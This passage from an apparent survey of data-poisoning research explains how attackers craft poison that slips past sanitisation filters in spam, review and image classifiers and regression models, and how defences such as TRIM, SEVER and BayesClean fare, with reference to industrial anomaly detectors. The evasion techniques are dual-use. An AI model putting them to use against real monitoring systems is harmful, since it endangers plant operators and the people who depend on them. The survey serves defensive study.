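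Koh and colleagues prove that placing poison in clusters does not make it weaker against two common linear classifiers, the SVM and logistic regression. If some set of poisoning points leads to a particular trained classifier, the attacker can get the same classifier from copies of two points, one per class, without using more records in total. The proof assumes that the filter's limits are fixed and that any point between two acceptable points of a class is also acceptable. The attack also needs much less computation, because the attacker has to optimise only two points instead of hundreds.

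The gradient version was still too slow for the largest dataset. In a faster method, the attacker first picks target weights that produce many errors on the test data but fit the training data well, then looks for poisoning points that would make training end at those weights. Because the target weights are fixed, the attacker no longer has to trace how every small change in the poison affects the trained model.

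### Spam, reviews and images

With 3% poison, Koh and colleagues' attacks on linear SVMs raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset (about 124 poisoned emails) and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews (about 750 poisoned reviews), whichever filter the defender used. The earlier attacks they tested, which didn't account for filtering, all failed to evade the filters, in line with Paudice and colleagues' results.

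The image datasets were harder to poison. The gradient attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on one called Dogfish and had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7. How well the classes are separated and the number of features may explain part of the difference.

Koh and colleagues also compared the filters. The class-average filter was essential, because without it the attacker could place poison at any distance. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points. It mattered most on the digits, where the attack reached an error of 4% with only 1% poison when the defender didn't use it. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters made almost no difference to the attacks.

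The poisoned emails and reviews are lists of word counts, which may not correspond to any grammatical text. A person reading them might notice this, but Koh and colleagues consider the case where the dataset is too large for anyone to read.

### From classifiers to anomaly detectors

The models attacked in these experiments are supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled records of both classes, so the increase in test error from 3% to 24% can't be converted into a false-negative rate for a detector trained only on normal data. The proof that two points are enough covers only a specific group of linear classifiers, which doesn't include autoencoders, for example.

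The argument about clusters does apply, because it depends on the filter, not on the model trained afterwards. Poison made from real attacks may even form clusters without any planning. For instance, records randomly injected from a single SWaT attack are probably similar enough to each other that a nearest-neighbour filter would leave them in the archive.

An attacker who wants to poison an archive could also treat the sanitisation filter as a constraint. The poison would have to pass that filter instead of, or as well as, the plant monitor that Kravchik and colleagues' poison had to get past.

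The main difference is that normal-only training has no labels to falsify. An attacker who poisons a spam filter can mark an ordinary spam message as legitimate. If the two classes overlap, the message's content isn't unusual for either class, and the wrong label does the damage. In normal-only training, a record in the middle of the normal data does the detector little harm. To make the detector accept something new, an attacker generally has to add records near or beyond the edge of the normal data, where a distance-based filter is more likely to catch them. Such a filter may therefore protect an anomaly detector better than it protected the Enron classifier, though an attacker with repeated access could still move the edge in small steps.

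The slab filter needs the averages of two classes, so it has no direct equivalent for a detector trained only on normal data. A defender of such a detector therefore loses one of the two filters that most limited Koh and colleagues' attacks.

### Trading damage for stealth

Koh and colleagues' poison must satisfy fixed limits, whereas *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose how much damage to give up for a lower risk of detection. The attack targets regression models, which predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

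The attacker chooses the poison to maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × R

Damage is the model's average squared error on clean validation data, R is the risk of detection, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about stealth. The researchers rescale both terms because otherwise one dominates, and the poison is either obvious outliers or ordinary-looking points, with nothing in between.

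They define R using the model trained on clean data. Let r be the distance of a poisoning point from that model's prediction, and σ the typical size of the prediction errors. For a single point, R is proportional to

(r² − σ²)²

This is zero when r = σ, 9σ⁴ when r = 2σ and 64σ⁴ when r = 3σ. The attacker can therefore place a point as far from the prediction as ordinary noise would put it without any penalty, but the penalty rises steeply beyond that distance. Many points at that distance on the wrong side of the line can still pull it away from the clean data.

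This strategy needs more poisoned data, which made up as much as 45% of the whole training set in the experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend such large shares by noting that industrial sensors often come from only a few suppliers, so a weakness in one device may let an attacker control many.

They tested linear regression on four datasets: loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use. For each defence, they report the percentage by which it reduces the error of an undefended model, so a defence that raises the error from 0.10 to 0.12 scores −20%. Even at α = 1, some defences reduced the error only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased it above that. At α = 0.1, most defences increased the error.

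One of these defences, TRIM, trains a model, keeps the records that fit it best, and repeats. This works while the poison fits worse than the clean data. But a large amount of poison shifts the model so far that clean records have the larger errors, and TRIM discards them instead. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoning points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of them.

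On the real datasets, part of the harm probably comes from the experimental settings. Defences that need a rejection rate in advance were set to discard 40% of the records, whatever the actual share of poison. With 5% poison, such a defence discards at least 35 of every 95 clean records, even if it finds all the poison. Stealthy poison also does less damage to an undefended model, so the same harm from filtering appears larger as a percentage. The negative gains are therefore good evidence against filtering so heavily without knowing how much poison there is, but weaker evidence that stealthy poison defeats a filter with a well-chosen rate.

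Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that needs no such rate. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects records that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data. DUTI, an earlier method that relies on trusted records, also did well on three of the four datasets. Its trusted set was only about 3% of the size of the training set, so this result is better evidence that a small trusted set can be useful than Paudice and colleagues' experiments are. DUTI did less well on the Boston data, where 3% came to eight records.

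Some anomaly detectors use a regression model to predict the next sensor reading and raise an alert if the actual reading is too different. Stealthy poison could distort those predictions, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured prediction error on clean data, not how many attacks such a detector would miss.

### Failed attacks and proved limits

The gradient search on SWaT showed that one attack's failure doesn't prove a defence is safe. A proof sets a limit that no attack can exceed as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

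On the digits 1 and 7, an attack designed to evade filtering did much more damage than one that ignored the filter. Paudice and colleagues' filter held the error to 7.0% at 20% poison against an attack that ignored it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked the same digits with 30% poison designed to evade filtering. According to Koh and colleagues, that attack raised the error by 39 percentage points. It moved the class averages so far that the slab filter stopped working. The comparison isn't exact, because the budgets and training sets differed and Paudice and colleagues fitted their filter to trusted data, which an attacker can't alter.

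Steinhardt and colleagues' main result is an approximate upper bound on the loss that an attacker can cause on a particular dataset. It assumes that the defender removes outliers before training and that the attacker can add only a given share of records. On the digits, the class-average and slab filters together guarantee that small amounts of poison, such as the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed, can't raise the error much. This suggests that Koh and colleagues' gradient attack failed there because of the filters, and not just because the search was poor.

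The limit depends on the dataset, so a defender has to recalculate it for each new one. The same two filters left the Enron classifier open to an error of 24%. The limit also depends on how much poison the attacker can add, as the attack with 30% poison shows.

Paudice and colleagues also point out that the bound applies to the loss that training minimises, which is a stand-in for the error rate, and that it may be quite loose. For an SVM, this is the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified record, so if the average loss can't exceed 0.1, at most 10% of records can be wrong. Records that the SVM classifies correctly by a narrow margin also add to the loss, so the true error may be far lower than the bound. A bound of 0.6 would allow an error of 60%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes.

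A defence with a proof of robustness can also fail if the proof's assumptions don't hold. SEVER, one of the defences in the regression experiments, has such a proof and works by removing records that have an unusual influence on training. Against stealthy poison, it often did worse than no defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that attackers who try to avoid detection usually violate the assumptions behind SEVER and similar methods.

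For anomaly detectors, the closest equivalent is Kloft and Laskov's proven limit on how far an attacker who controls a given share of the traffic can move a centroid. The proof relies on knowing exactly how each record changes the average. Kravchik and colleagues tested safeguards for autoencoder-based plant monitors, but those safeguards have no such proof, so a better attack might still defeat them.
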